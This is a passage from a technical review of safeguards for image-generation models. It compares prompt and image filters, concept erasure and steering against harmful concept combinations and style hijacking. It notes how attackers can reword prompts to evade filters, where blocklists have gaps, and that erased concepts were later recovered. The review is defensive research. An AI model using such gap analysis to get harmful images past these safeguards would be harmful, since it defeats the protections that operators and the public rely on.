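Deng and Chen told the "relevant stakeholders" about their results, but they do not report how OpenAI or Midjourney responded. Divide-and-Conquer later failed on Gemini, but Gemini belongs to Google, so that failure does not show whether either company blocked the attack. A proper check would run the same prompts on the same service before and after an update, along with newly written ones in case the provider had blocked only the published examples. The editing study comes closest to this comparison, and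 it found that OpenAI's newer GPT-4o produced harmful pictures more often than GPT-4V.

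## Experiments on prompt filters and image filters

Zhang and colleagues tested seven filters, and a combination of two, on TwoHamsters. They mixed FLUX.1's pictures of the harmful pairs with a smaller number of safe pictures and counted how many of each the filters flagged. One of the seven is a prompt filter, so it was given the prompts instead of the pictures.

### How the filters decide

The simplest prompt filters look for words on a list. NSFW-T, the prompt filter in this test, is a classifier that learned to sort text from labelled examples. michellejieli's *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification* describes it as a small language model fine-tuned on 14,317 Reddit posts to tell "not safe for work" text from the rest. It reads the whole prompt at once, so the argument against adding up separate scores for each concept does not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest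 that it does well because its training data were large and included implicit content, but 14,317 posts is a small collection, and Reddit posts do not much resemble image prompts.

Most image filters are also classifiers. They convert a picture into numerical features and use those to classify it as safe or unsafe, so they tend to detect only the kinds of harm in their training data. Stable Diffusion's safety checker and a detector called NSFW-I mainly detect sexual content. Q16, PerspectiveVision and MultiHeaded (the multi-headed detector from the *ART* experiments) cover a wider range of harms.

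LLaVA-Guard is a multimodal language model that takes an image as input and outputs a written verdict. In principle, an operator can extend such a filter to a new harm by describing the harm in the instructions, without collecting thousands of examples.

Zhang and colleagues class the combination of NSFW-T and Q16 as a multimodal check, but it seems to flag a sample whenever either filter does, and neither filter has access to the other's input. The experiment therefore includes no check that evaluates the prompt and image together.

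### Recall and false alarms

The table gives each filter's recall (the share of harmful samples it flags), its false-alarm rate (the share of safe samples it flags), and the share of its flags that would be correct on a service where one request in 100 is harmful. Zhang and colleagues published the recall figures. The last two columns are calculated from their other results.

| Filter | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct flags at 1 in 100 |
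|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 0% | 0% | no flags |
| NSFW-I | 0.60% | 0% | too few flags to say |
| MultiHeaded | 21.46% | 0.6% | 27% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.74% | 1.2% | 17% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 46.86% | 1.0% | 32% |
| Q16 | 52.93% | 1.2% | 31% |
| NSFW-T | 83.07% | 35% | 2% |
| NSFW-T with Q16 | 92.10% | 35% | 3% |

The false-alarm rates follow from the make-up of the test set. Stable Diffusion's checker caught no harmful samples but was still 7.88% accurate. Its only correct answers were safe samples that it did not flag, so about 7.9% of the set must be safe. The results for NSFW-I imply the same share.

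Out of every 1,000 samples, then, about 921 are harmful and 79 are safe. NSFW-T and Q16 together flag 848 of the harmful ones. Their precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 96.82%, so they flag about 876 samples in total. The other 28 are false alarms, which make up 35% of the safe samples. NSFW-T has the same false-alarm rate on its own, so adding Q16 causes almost no extra false alarms.

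Zhang and colleagues recognise that having so few safe samples inflates precision, and they recommend judging the filters by recall and F1, a kind of average of recall and precision. But the shortage of safe samples inflates F1 too. A filter that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 92.1% and an F1 of 95.9%, which is higher than the 94.40% scored by the best filter in the test.

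On a real service, nearly all requests are harmless, and the ranking is very different. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. NSFW-T and Q16 together would stop 92 of the 100, but also about 3,500 harmless requests. Q16 alone would stop 53 harmful requests and about 120 harmless ones. A commercial service could not refuse a third of its customers' ordinary requests, but it might tolerate Q16's mistakes, especially if a slower, more careful check reviewed whatever Q16 flagged.

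The one in 100 is an assumption. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 4% of Q16's flags would be correct.

Q16's false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it rests on very few pictures. The published figures fit a set of about 500 safe samples, which is also the number of prompts for harmless combinations in TwoHamsters, although Zhang and colleagues do not specify which safe pictures they used. If the set was that size, Q16 wrongly flagged only about six pictures, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate would run from 0.4% to 2.6%, and between 17% and 55% of its flags could be correct. NSFW-T's 35% false-alarm rate would represent about 177 prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain it. That rate may still be lower on prompts from real users, since language models wrote many of the TwoHamsters prompts.

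Zhang and colleagues say that NSFW-T and Q16 catch complementary sets of harmful samples. More precisely, their misses look independent. NSFW-T misses 16.93% of the samples and Q16 misses 47.07%, so if their misses were independent, 8.0% would get past both filters. The observed figure is 7.9%. A third filter with independent misses would lower this further but add its own false alarms.

### The same filters on openly risky prompts

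A filter may have low recall on TwoHamsters because it is weak in general, rather than because it struggles with combinations. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested some of the same filters on 6,432 prompts they had edited to make the risky content clear. They attached each filter to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated two pictures per prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that still produced at least one risky picture.

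| Filter | All prompts | Explicit pornography | Bloody content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 67.6% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| NSFW-T | 17.0% | 1.3% | 26.1% |
| NSFW-I | 66.2% | 17.2% | 67.0% |
| Q16 | 51.0% | 83.4% | 18.0% |
| All four | 8.9% | 0% | 11.2% |

NSFW-I blocks most pornographic images but almost no bloody ones, so its near-zero recall on TwoHamsters is unsurprising. It would miss most of the images in TwoHamsters even if their harm were obvious.

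More surprisingly, the results for NSFW-T and Q16 give no sign that harmful combinations are harder to catch than openly risky requests. On *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, NSFW-T cut the number of prompts that produced a risky picture by 78% compared with no filter, and Q16 cut it by 35%. On the harmful combinations, recall was 83% for NSFW-T and 53% for Q16. The two tests measure different things, though, since a prompt in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* counts as risky if just one of its two pictures gets through.

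That result is hard to reconcile with the TwoHamsters study's explanation that filters trained on explicit content cannot detect harm that arises from the relation between concepts. One possible reason is that the wording of the prompts hints at the harm, since the language model that wrote them was instructed to convey a particular kind of harm through the scene. Some pairs also include a knife or a syringe, which an image filter could flag without detecting how the object relates to the rest of the scene.

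An attacker who knows about NSFW-T can also reword prompts to evade it. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports that attacks that use a language model to rewrite the prompt often produced risky images despite this filter, especially one attack based on metaphor. TwoHamsters excludes disguised wording, so the filter's recall against a determined attacker would probably be below 83%.

The keyword list has the best result of any single filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, but it naturally matches the benchmark's prompts because the researchers took its words from them. For most categories they used about 20 of the most frequent risky words, and they added the politicians, logos and cartoon characters that appear in the prompts. The list also contains "bag", "cash", "store" and "dark", and the researchers did not count how many harmless prompts these words would block. It includes both "syringe" and "white powder",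 which TwoHamsters treats as two harmless concepts. The list would block that combination, but it would also block any prompt that mentions a nurse holding a syringe.

### Retraining filters on harmful combinations

Some of the filters may have failed because their training data contained few pictures of this kind. Zhang and colleagues tested this by retraining MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision on TwoHamsters, using two different splits of the data.

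The first division randomly assigned half of the samples to training and half to testing, so the test could include new pictures of a pair from the training set, such as a child in an arcade. The second division split the list of pairs, so the test contained only pairs that the filter had not trained on. The table shows the recall in each case.

| Filter | Before retraining | Known pairs | Unseen pairs |
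|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.46% | 90.56% | 68.26% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.74% | 84.87% | 69.89% |

The results for known pairs show whether a filter can recognise new pictures of a combination, such as a hateful meme, after an operator has learned of it, generated examples and updated the filter. These results apply when many people copy the same idea. The results for unseen pairs show whether the filter would recognise a combination that nobody has reported. They are the better guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose such a combination.

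Zhang and colleagues emphasise the drop between the two columns and call the retrained filters brittle. The same results can also be read more hopefully, because retraining still tripled MultiHeaded's recall on unseen pairs. The filters evidently learned something that carries over to new pairs.

However, a filter may catch unseen pairs by recognizing single concepts rather than how the concepts relate. Fire, wine bottles and children each appear in four of the 51 pairs. A filter that learned to flag fire from training on Notre-Dame in flames would also catch a burning school, which counts as an unseen pair. A stricter test would keep all pairs with fire out of the training data.

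Recall also rises if a filter simply flags more of everything, so the false alarms matter here as well. Zhang and colleagues do not give the retrained filters' precision in their discussion, but it follows from recall (R) and F1:

precision = F1 · R / (2R − F1)

For MultiHeaded, this gives about 68% on known pairs and 50% on unseen ones. PerspectiveVision does much better on known pairs, with about 88%.

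MultiHeaded's precision before retraining was 99.76%, but this is not comparable with its precision after retraining. In the original test set, where 92% of the samples are harmful, a filter with the retrained MultiHeaded's recall on known pairs would have a precision of at least 91% even if it flagged every safe picture. The retraining tests must therefore have contained a much larger share of safe samples, so comparing F1 before and after retraining is also misleading. The share of safe samples does not affect recall, which depends only on the harmful ones.

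TwoHamsters has two single-concept prompts for every prompt that requests a harmful pair. If the retraining tests had the same proportions, MultiHeaded wrongly flagged about 22% of the safe pictures in the test on known pairs and 34% in the test on unseen pairs, while PerspectiveVision wrongly flagged about 6% in the test on known pairs. Zhang and colleagues do not describe the tests' actual proportions, so the true rates may differ, but MultiHeaded probably gained much of its recall by becoming less selective.

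The retrained filters may also share a weakness of the study's automatic judge, which could do well on these data by flagging any picture that contains both concepts, even harmless ones.

### Paired training examples

A training set can prevent this shortcut by matching each harmful combination with a harmless one that shares most of its content. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) used such a set in *Compositional Unalignment* to train chat models that read images. They had a model write two requests for each of 700 photographs, one harmless and one dangerous only in combination with the photograph. The chat models learned to help with the first and refuse the second. Since every photograph came with both kinds of request, a model could not learn to refuse based on the photograph alone.

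These 1,400 examples raised one model's share of safe answers on a separate test from 26.3% to 69.5%, but they also raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.2% to 7.0%. A second model's share of safe answers rose from 13.2% to 73.7%, and it then refused 6.3% of harmless requests.

A larger-scale method, which used about 123,000 annotated items and several stages of training, reached 61.1% safe answers on the first model while refusing 42.3% of harmless requests. Part of the difference between the two methods may arise because Lee and colleagues designed the smaller set specifically for harmful combinations. They also warn that a good score on such a test does not show how robust the training is.

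This experiment generated no pictures, so its results do not carry over to image filters, but its design could. A filter might train on a picture of a child at a pinball table, labelled safe, and a similar picture of a child at a slot machine, labelled unsafe. Most of the work would be producing the second picture of each pair and getting people to agree on the labels.

### Filters that reason about the whole scene

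A multimodal language model can describe how the people and objects in a picture relate, which should make it better at judging combinations of them. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* includes such a detector, and its results suggest that the model also needs to be told what to detect.

For each risky prompt, the researchers had written down which visible elements made its pictures risky. In their "reason-driven" detector, a multimodal model receives the picture and this reason and judges whether they match. For comparison, they gave the same models a general definition of the category, such as illegal trade, instead of the reason.

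All six models did better with the reasons, by 12 to 21 percentage points. The best result came from a small model, Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, whose average accuracy on risky pictures rose from 71.0% to 91.8%.

The change was greatest for illegal trade, where the same model went from 2.4% to 86.0%. This category is close to conceptual recombination because its pictures can combine elements that are harmless on their own, such as a man, a bag and some banknotes. The researchers created the prompts by asking GPT-4o for visual elements associated with illegal activity and combining them at random. Typical reasons mention secretive meetings or cash changing hands under a table. With only the general definition, none of the six models recognised more than about 5% of these pictures, although all six recognised more than 88% of the bloody ones.

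LLaVA-Guard's results on TwoHamsters fit this pattern. It helped confirm the labels when Zhang and colleagues specified the harm to look for, but it flagged fewer than half of the harmful images in the filter test. Only a test that includes harmless images would show whether such hints also cause false positives.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* does not report a false-positive rate for its detector. The detector's 91.8% score appears to be the share of risky pictures it recognised, with no safe pictures in the test, so a detector that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The 3-billion-parameter model also beat the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 89.5%. This is a little suspicious, because the smaller model may just be more likely to answer "yes" to whatever description it receives.

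The written reasons are a bigger obstacle to using the method on a live service, because nobody knows in advance which reason applies to a new request. If the service compared every picture with one reason for each of the 51 TwoHamsters pairs, a false-alarm rate of just 1% per comparison would flag about 40% of harmless pictures at least once, if the errors were independent. Another model could read the prompt and suggest a likely reason, which would turn the detector into a joint check of prompt and picture, but that model would have to recognise the harmful combination by itself. The detector is much better suited to scoring the benchmark, as the researchers proposed, because the reasons already exist there.

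### Filters in a commercial service

OpenAI already runs a reasoning model as a filter. The *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) describes a test with 3,112 prompts that the company wrote to break its own rules. Without the filters, 685 of the resulting pictures would have violated the policy, according to an automated grader. The prompt layer flagged 77.2% of these and the image layer 87.3%. Together they flagged 96.1%, which left 27 pictures unflagged, or 0.9% of all the prompts.

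OpenAI's image layer did better than its prompt layer, whereas among the open filters, the prompt filter NSFW-T had higher recall than any image filter. OpenAI's image layer is a multimodal model trained to reason about the company's content policies, so it can use more information than a classifier like Q16 to judge an image.

The product's "thinking" mode shows why recall can be a poor measure of a whole system. In this mode the filters together caught only 87.5% of the violating pictures, but 99.2% of prompts had a safe outcome, slightly more than in the standard mode. The model had already turned many harmful requests into harmless ones, so fewer violating pictures reached the filters, and those that did were probably harder to recognise.

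The 0.9% is far below the TwoHamsters result for GPT-image-2, presumably the same underlying model, where about 84% of written requests produced a harmful picture containing both concepts. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues used the API, whose filters may differ from ChatGPT's. The main reason is probably that the two tests define harm differently. OpenAI's grader applied OpenAI's policy, which a picture of Notre-Dame on fire probably does not violate. The card does not report how many of its test prompts relied on combinations, so it does not show how well the filters handle pairs that OpenAI itself would forbid, such as underage gambling.

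OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a reasoning model that now analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt to catch malicious edits. This check is relevant to attacks that add a second harmless concept to a harmless picture. The reasoning model also inspects the finished picture. With the more capable of two new image models, 1.09% of adversarial prompts led to an unsafe picture reaching the user, compared with 1.64% for the previous version. According to the card, this difference is not statistically significant. By category, the new rate ranged from 0% for extremism to 2.86% for criminal and other wrongdoing.

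Neither card measures how often the filters block harmless requests from ordinary users. Without that number, OpenAI's filters can't be compared fairly with the open ones, because a filter can have high recall and still raise many false alarms, as NSFW-T did.

### Rules on artists' names

In style hijacking, the nudity or blood is visible in the picture, so an image filter should have a better chance of catching it than it would with conceptual recombination. The results from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* support this only if the filter covers that type of content. NSFW-I reduced explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2% of prompts but barely affected blood, and Q16 did roughly the reverse. An operator would need both, or one filter with a wider range. The study did not compare paintings with photographs, so it doesn't show whether these filters are more lenient towards art.

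A service can also refuse a prompt that names an artist before generating an image. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* reports that the system card for GPT-4o's image generator, which OpenAI released in March 2025, describes a refusal of requests for images in the style of a living artist. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reports that OpenAI later clarified that it blocks the styles of individual living artists but permits broader studio styles. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, the studio exception is meant to allow creative fan work.

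Enforcement was uneven at first. When The Decoder requested pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, it received a copyright warning on some attempts and the picture on others. The 2026 system cards do not mention artists' names, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies in the same form.

The word "living" shows that the rule is meant to protect working artists from imitation. It applies to them whether their work is gruesome or innocuous. The rule is a sensible defence against style mimicry, but when used against style hijacking it refuses many harmless requests and misses many harmful ones.

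The most obvious gap in the rule is that it doesn't cover dead artists. Many painters who specialised in nudes, battles or martyrdoms died centuries ago, and a model can learn their usual subjects from reproductions just as it learns those of a living artist.

The other gap is that a prompt can describe a style by its mood, movement or medium without naming anyone, so even a rule that blocked every name would miss it. In the MODX experiments with harmless subjects, words for a theme or mood were almost as effective as artists' names. The exception for studios also leaves studio styles available, though most of them are presumably harmless.

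A blocklist aimed at style hijacking would have to select names by what the model draws in response to them. The operator could generate pictures of plain subjects with each name, count how many contain nudity or gore, and block the worst names or check them closely. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* already lists blocklists among that model's safeguards, but this list would need a new test for each model, since the name that made Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw nude women had no such effect on Stable Diffusion XL.

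## Experiments on removing concepts, combinations and styles from the model

Filters leave the model unchanged, so someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch them off. Concept erasure changes the model's weights instead. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known early method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). Researchers still use ESD as a baseline for new methods, including *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), which deal with newer kinds of image model.

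### How ESD works

ESD needs no example pictures, only a short description of the concept, such as "nudity" or an artist's name. It aims for a model whose pictures follow the distribution

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

where x is a picture, c is the concept and η sets the strength of the erasure. P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that the picture shows the concept. Suppose two pictures were equally likely before, and this probability is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. With η = 1, the second picture becomes nine times as likely as the first.

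A diffusion model works with noise estimates, so Gandikota and colleagues turn this aim into a training target. Write ε* for the estimate of the original network, which stays frozen, and ε_θ for the estimate of the copy in training. The copy learns to match

ε_θ(zₜ, c, t) ← ε*(zₜ, ∅, t) − η · [ε*(zₜ, c, t) − ε*(zₜ, ∅, t)]

The right-hand side is classifier-free guidance with a negative weight, so the word "nudity" now moves the picture away from nudity.

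At each training step, the copy partly generates a picture of the concept. The frozen network makes two noise estimates for this picture, one with the concept as the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the copy is trained towards the combination above. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 steps and report that ESD removes sexual content about as well as retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered images. That retraining took 150,000 GPU-hours, and the resulting version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts from the I2P prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

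When someone prompts the edited model with an erased word, guidance also amplifies the avoidance, so the picture may resemble the concept less than a picture from an empty prompt does. This may be why *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for turning erased concepts into completely unrelated ones. *CRCE* (2025) similarly criticises ESD for removing its target without accounting for how other concepts relate to it.

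The side effects depend on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, so it mostly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u changes the other layers and suppresses the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, since many prompts lead to nudity without referring to it.

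They also claim that nobody can circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights, but studies in 2026 recovered supposedly erased concepts from edited models.

### Erasing one concept to stop a scene

An operator could use ESD against conceptual recombination by erasing one of the combined concepts. With "syringe" erased, the model cannot draw a syringe beside white powder, but it also cannot draw one for a vaccination leaflet or a nursing textbook. Erasing "child" would address four of the 51 TwoHamsters pairs at once, but the model could then no longer draw children in schools, at birthday parties or in family photographs.

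Erasing the whole phrase, such as "a child in an arcade", looks more precise but has a similar problem. If concepts combine roughly as in the formula for composable diffusion, the difference that the phrase makes is a sum:

ε*(child, arcade) − ε*(∅) ≈ [ε*(child) − ε*(∅)] + [ε*(arcade) − ε*(∅)]

ESD cannot subtract gambling alone, so it trains the copy to move away from this whole sum, including children and arcades. The sum only approximates a real sentence, but experiments on combinations show this kind of damage.

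In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) erased combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style. They retrained the model until a classifier no longer found either the object or the style in pictures of the target combination. Then they tested whether the model could still draw other combinations. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on pictures of these other combinations, which was 98.8% before any erasure. COGFD is their method, and UCE and SalUn are earlier ones.

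| Method | Object, when shared with the erased combination | Style, when shared with the erased combination | Object, nothing shared | Style, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% | 91.4% | 89.1% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% | 97.5% |

After ESD had erased the sketched cat, for example, the model often failed to draw cats in other styles. After SalUn, the model mostly kept the object but lost the style. Training until both parts disappear is a harsh way to use ESD. A weaker erasure would presumably do less damage, but it would also leave more of the target.

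### Erasing a combination but keeping its parts

COGFD addresses conceptual recombination more directly because it is designed to prevent concepts from appearing together while leaving each one intact. It has two stages.

In the first stage, language models list other combinations with the same meaning, since erasing "kids drink wine" achieves little if "boys drink beer" still produces an image of underage drinking. One copy of GPT-4 takes a combination and its theme, here underage drinking, and builds a graph that links the combination to its parts (conjunction), to others with the same meaning (equivalence) and to more specific cases (inclusion). Another copy checks the graph and flags errors for correction. In one example, the first copy had listed young people drinking any beverage as a case of children drinking wine, and the check narrowed this to alcoholic drinks. Without the correction,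 COGFD might have trained the image model not to draw teenagers drinking juice.

The second stage retrains the model. For any prompt p, let D(p) be the distance between the noise estimates of the edited and original networks, added up over the early steps of generation. For a combination m with parts c₁ to cₖ, training minimises

L = α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ))

The first term shrinks as the edited network's estimate for the combination moves away from the original. The second grows if the estimates for the separate parts change. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1, which puts most of the weight on preserving the parts. The first term contributes at most 0.1 to the loss, while the second rises from 0.9 to about 2.4 when the parts' distances total 1.

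COGFD uses the early steps because they settle the main shapes and layout of a picture, while later steps fill in detail. Nie and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 using CLIP scores. Training on the first quarter of the steps lowered the score for the erased combinations from 33.13 to 22.38, but lowered the score for their parts only from 31.40 to 29.75. Training on the last quarter hardly affected the combinations, which still scored 30.97. Without the graph's conjunction links, COGFD had no list of parts to protect, and the score for the parts fell to 25.02.

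For harmful content, the researchers built the HarmfulCmb test set, which has ten themes and 100 combinations per theme. Half of the themes concern minors, and the others include drink-driving and smoking during pregnancy. For each theme, they gave every erasure method one combination and tested the method on the other 99, with five images for each combination. On all ten themes, human judges found fewer inappropriate images with COGFD than with any of five rival methods.

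This is good evidence that the graph helps COGFD cover variations of a theme. However, ChatGPT wrote the test combinations and GPT-4 wrote the graphs, so some of the "unseen" combinations may already have been in the graphs, which would favour COGFD. The comparison also omits the unmodified model, so it doesn't show how many inappropriate images COGFD prevented.

### A test on SDXL

Zhang and colleagues tested COGFD and eight other defences on SDXL as part of TwoHamsters. They used only the ten pairs with the most prompts (four, according to one passage) because erasure requires separate training for each pair. The table shows averages over the pairs. "Single concepts" is the share of images that show the requested concept when the prompt contains only one concept. "Unrelated pairs" is the rendering rate for TwoHamsters pairs that share no concept with the erased pair.

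| Defence | Rendering rate | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate | Single concepts | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.28% | 22.75% | 6.22% | 95.93% | 88.52% |
| System prompt | 78.61% | 26.60% | 8.53% | 96.49% | 78.22% |
| Negative prompt | 71.44% | 34.12% | 9.82% | 94.47% | 71.75% |
| ESD | 66.85% | 39.87% | 14.89% | 93.31% | 71.85% |
| UCE | 65.67% | 38.60% | 10.76% | 93.07% | 70.17% |
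| RECE | 71.53% | 32.36% | 6.92% | 86.48% | 66.97% |
| SPEED | 69.51% | 37.57% | 12.28% | 93.16% | 73.78% |
| PromptSlider | 79.70% | 24.38% | 6.47% | 95.85% | 74.08% |
| KSCU | 61.00% | 44.62% | 13.13% | 91.32% | 71.41% |
| COGFD | 69.64% | 37.57% | 11.78% | 95.44% | 74.48% |

None of the defences comes close to solving the problem. Without a defence, about 77% of requests produced a harmful picture containing both concepts. COGFD reduced this to 62% and KSCU to 55%. KSCU had the best defence rate, but several of the TwoHamsters researchers also developed it, so its result is not independent.

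COGFD kept the single concepts almost intact, as intended, but it still drew both concepts together in 69.64% of images, which it is supposed to prevent. ESD, which was not designed for combinations, had better defence and conditional defence rates than COGFD but did slightly more damage to single concepts.

The reported score on unrelated pairs fell sharply, from 88.52% to 74.48% with COGFD and 71.41% with KSCU, but the 88.52% baseline is doubtful. In the main TwoHamsters experiment, unmodified SDXL drew both concepts for only 76.78% of all the harmful pairs, and leaving out a few pairs should not raise that to 88.52%. Even the system prompt, which does not change the weights and slightly improved the drawing of single concepts, supposedly lowered the score on unrelated pairs by ten points. The baseline may come from different prompts or settings. If the true baseline was nearer 77%, COGFD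 did little damage to unrelated pairs.

Zhang and colleagues write that KSCU caused the largest losses, but in their results RECE caused larger losses on both single concepts and unrelated pairs.

### Why COGFD did worse than in its own paper

The model is probably part of the reason. Nie and colleagues developed COGFD on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Zhang and colleagues note that researchers had optimised most of these methods for version 1.4. SDXL is larger and has a second text encoder. The balance in COGFD's loss may also be wrong for SDXL, since the size of D depends on the network's output. Zhang and colleagues used each method's default settings, which makes the comparison fair but may understate how well the methods could perform with careful tuning.

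The prompts also differ in that the published HarmfulCmb examples are short phrases that usually name the harmful activity, such as a child smoking. TwoHamsters prompts describe whole scenes, and many of the pairs only imply the harm. Training a model against a short phrase may have little effect on what it draws from a long description of the same scene. The ten pairs also seem easier than average for SDXL to draw, since its rendering rate was higher on them than on the full set.

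Finally, people judged the pictures for HarmfulCmb, while TwoHamsters used its automatic judge, which may flag any picture that contains both concepts. Such flagging could lower COGFD's conditional defence rate, but it would not explain the high rendering rate. Testing COGFD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the TwoHamsters prompts would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of model.

Even a perfect version of COGFD would block some harmless images. Erasing the combination of "child" and "arcade", for example, would also prevent a picture of a child playing pinball. The test on SDXL did not measure this loss, because its harmless combinations involve other concepts.

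More aggressive erasure can also make a model look safe by making it worse at composing images in general. A published summary of *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026), which compares 16 erasure methods, reports that aggressive methods damage a model's ability to count objects, place them and give each the right properties. A model with this damage may fail to draw a harmful combination, but it will also fail at many ordinary requests.

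### Erasing an artist's style

For style hijacking, the operator can erase the artist's name, which few users would miss as much as they would miss "child". The main risk is damage to other artists' styles. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, parts of it also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles. ESD-x largely avoided this because it removed the style only when the prompt named him, but it may not work on prompts that describe his style without naming him.

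In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined why styles are hard to remove cleanly. They took more than 70 erased concepts of each type (celebrities, objects and artists' styles) and copied the edited cross-attention layers into the original model one at a time. The most important of the 16 layers accounted for 72.4% of the total effect for celebrities, 26.2% for objects and 20.9% for styles. Styles are therefore slightly more spread out across the layers than objects.

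For each erasure, they also measured damage to 24 other concepts, divided equally into those closely, moderately and distantly related to the target. When they erased styles, the damage was spread almost evenly, with 34.5% in the close group and 32.5% in the distant group. When they erased objects, the shares were 39.4% and 29.4%. A developer who protects only the most similar artists during erasure would therefore miss much of the damage. These are shares of the total, so they don't show whether erasing a style does more damage overall than erasing an object.

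Their alternative, CAPE, leaves the weights alone and weakens the style while the model generates the picture. It compares the network's internal features for three prompts: the requested subject in the protected style (A), a different subject in the same style (P), and the requested subject in another style (N). It then looks for directions u that maximise

J(u) = uᵀ(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u / uᵀ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

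Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how two sets of features vary together. The numerator is large for directions that A and P share, which should reflect the style. The denominator penalises directions that A and N share, which should reflect the subject. CAPE then subtracts part of the style directions from the keys and values in the network's self-attention, where the parts of the picture exchange information. It subtracts more where the style is stronger.

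In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven artists' styles, CAPE changed brushwork and texture more than the rival methods, and CLIP still recognised 97.5% of the objects named in the prompts. ESD-x and the erasure method MACE scored higher on two other measures of style removal. The test used only three prompts per style, with five images each.

These experiments measured protection against copying. Gandikota and colleagues asked people how closely pictures resembled an artist's work, and the CAPE experiments measured changes in style and whether the requested subject remained. A method that removes the brushstrokes but leaves a nude figure that the artist's name introduced may succeed by these measures and still fail completely against style hijacking.

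Either method might remove the nude too. ESD steers the model away from everything the artist's name adds, including the usual subjects. In CAPE, nudity would count as part of the protected style if it appeared with both subjects in that style but not in the other style. But CAPE takes its features from a shallow part of the network and is designed to preserve the composition, so it may mainly affect texture. A direct test would pair plain subjects with artists' names that add nudity or gore, and count the harmful pictures before and after erasure.

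### Steering during generation

CAPE belongs to a family of methods that steer each picture as the model makes it. An early example is Safe Latent Diffusion, the method by Schramowski and colleagues that adds a push away from a written list of unsafe concepts. A simpler version is the negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

guided estimate = ε_θ(zₜ, n, t) + w · [ε_θ(zₜ, c, t) − ε_θ(zₜ, n, t)]

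Here n is the text describing what the picture should avoid. When w is above 1, the estimate moves towards the prompt c and away from n.

An operator can change n in seconds, whereas erasure needs training. As with filters, anyone who runs the model at home can leave the steering out. Steering also seems limited even when it works as intended. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports that Safe Latent Diffusion, negative prompts and a similar method all had difficulty reducing nudity beyond a certain point. The paper suggests that ESD has the same limit because it is trained on the same kind of negative guidance.

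On the ten TwoHamsters pairs, a negative prompt raised the defence rate from 22.75% to 34.12%, only about three points below the rate COGFD achieved with retraining. But the negative prompt also reduced the share of harmless combinations that SDXL drew correctly from 89.80% to 83.60%, while COGFD barely changed it, at 89.62%.

*GrOCE* (2025) describes a more selective approach that alters a prompt only if its meaning includes the target concept. It builds a graph of related concepts and removes the smallest set that cuts every path to the target. This suits a single concept, such as a style. For a combination such as underage gambling, though, "arcade" may connect to gambling whether or not a child is present, so cutting that path could also remove arcades from pictures of adults.

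An operator could instead apply steering only when a prompt names both concepts, which would not affect pictures of only children or only arcades. The operator would still need a list of harmful pairs, and that list would have the same gaps as a prompt filter's list.
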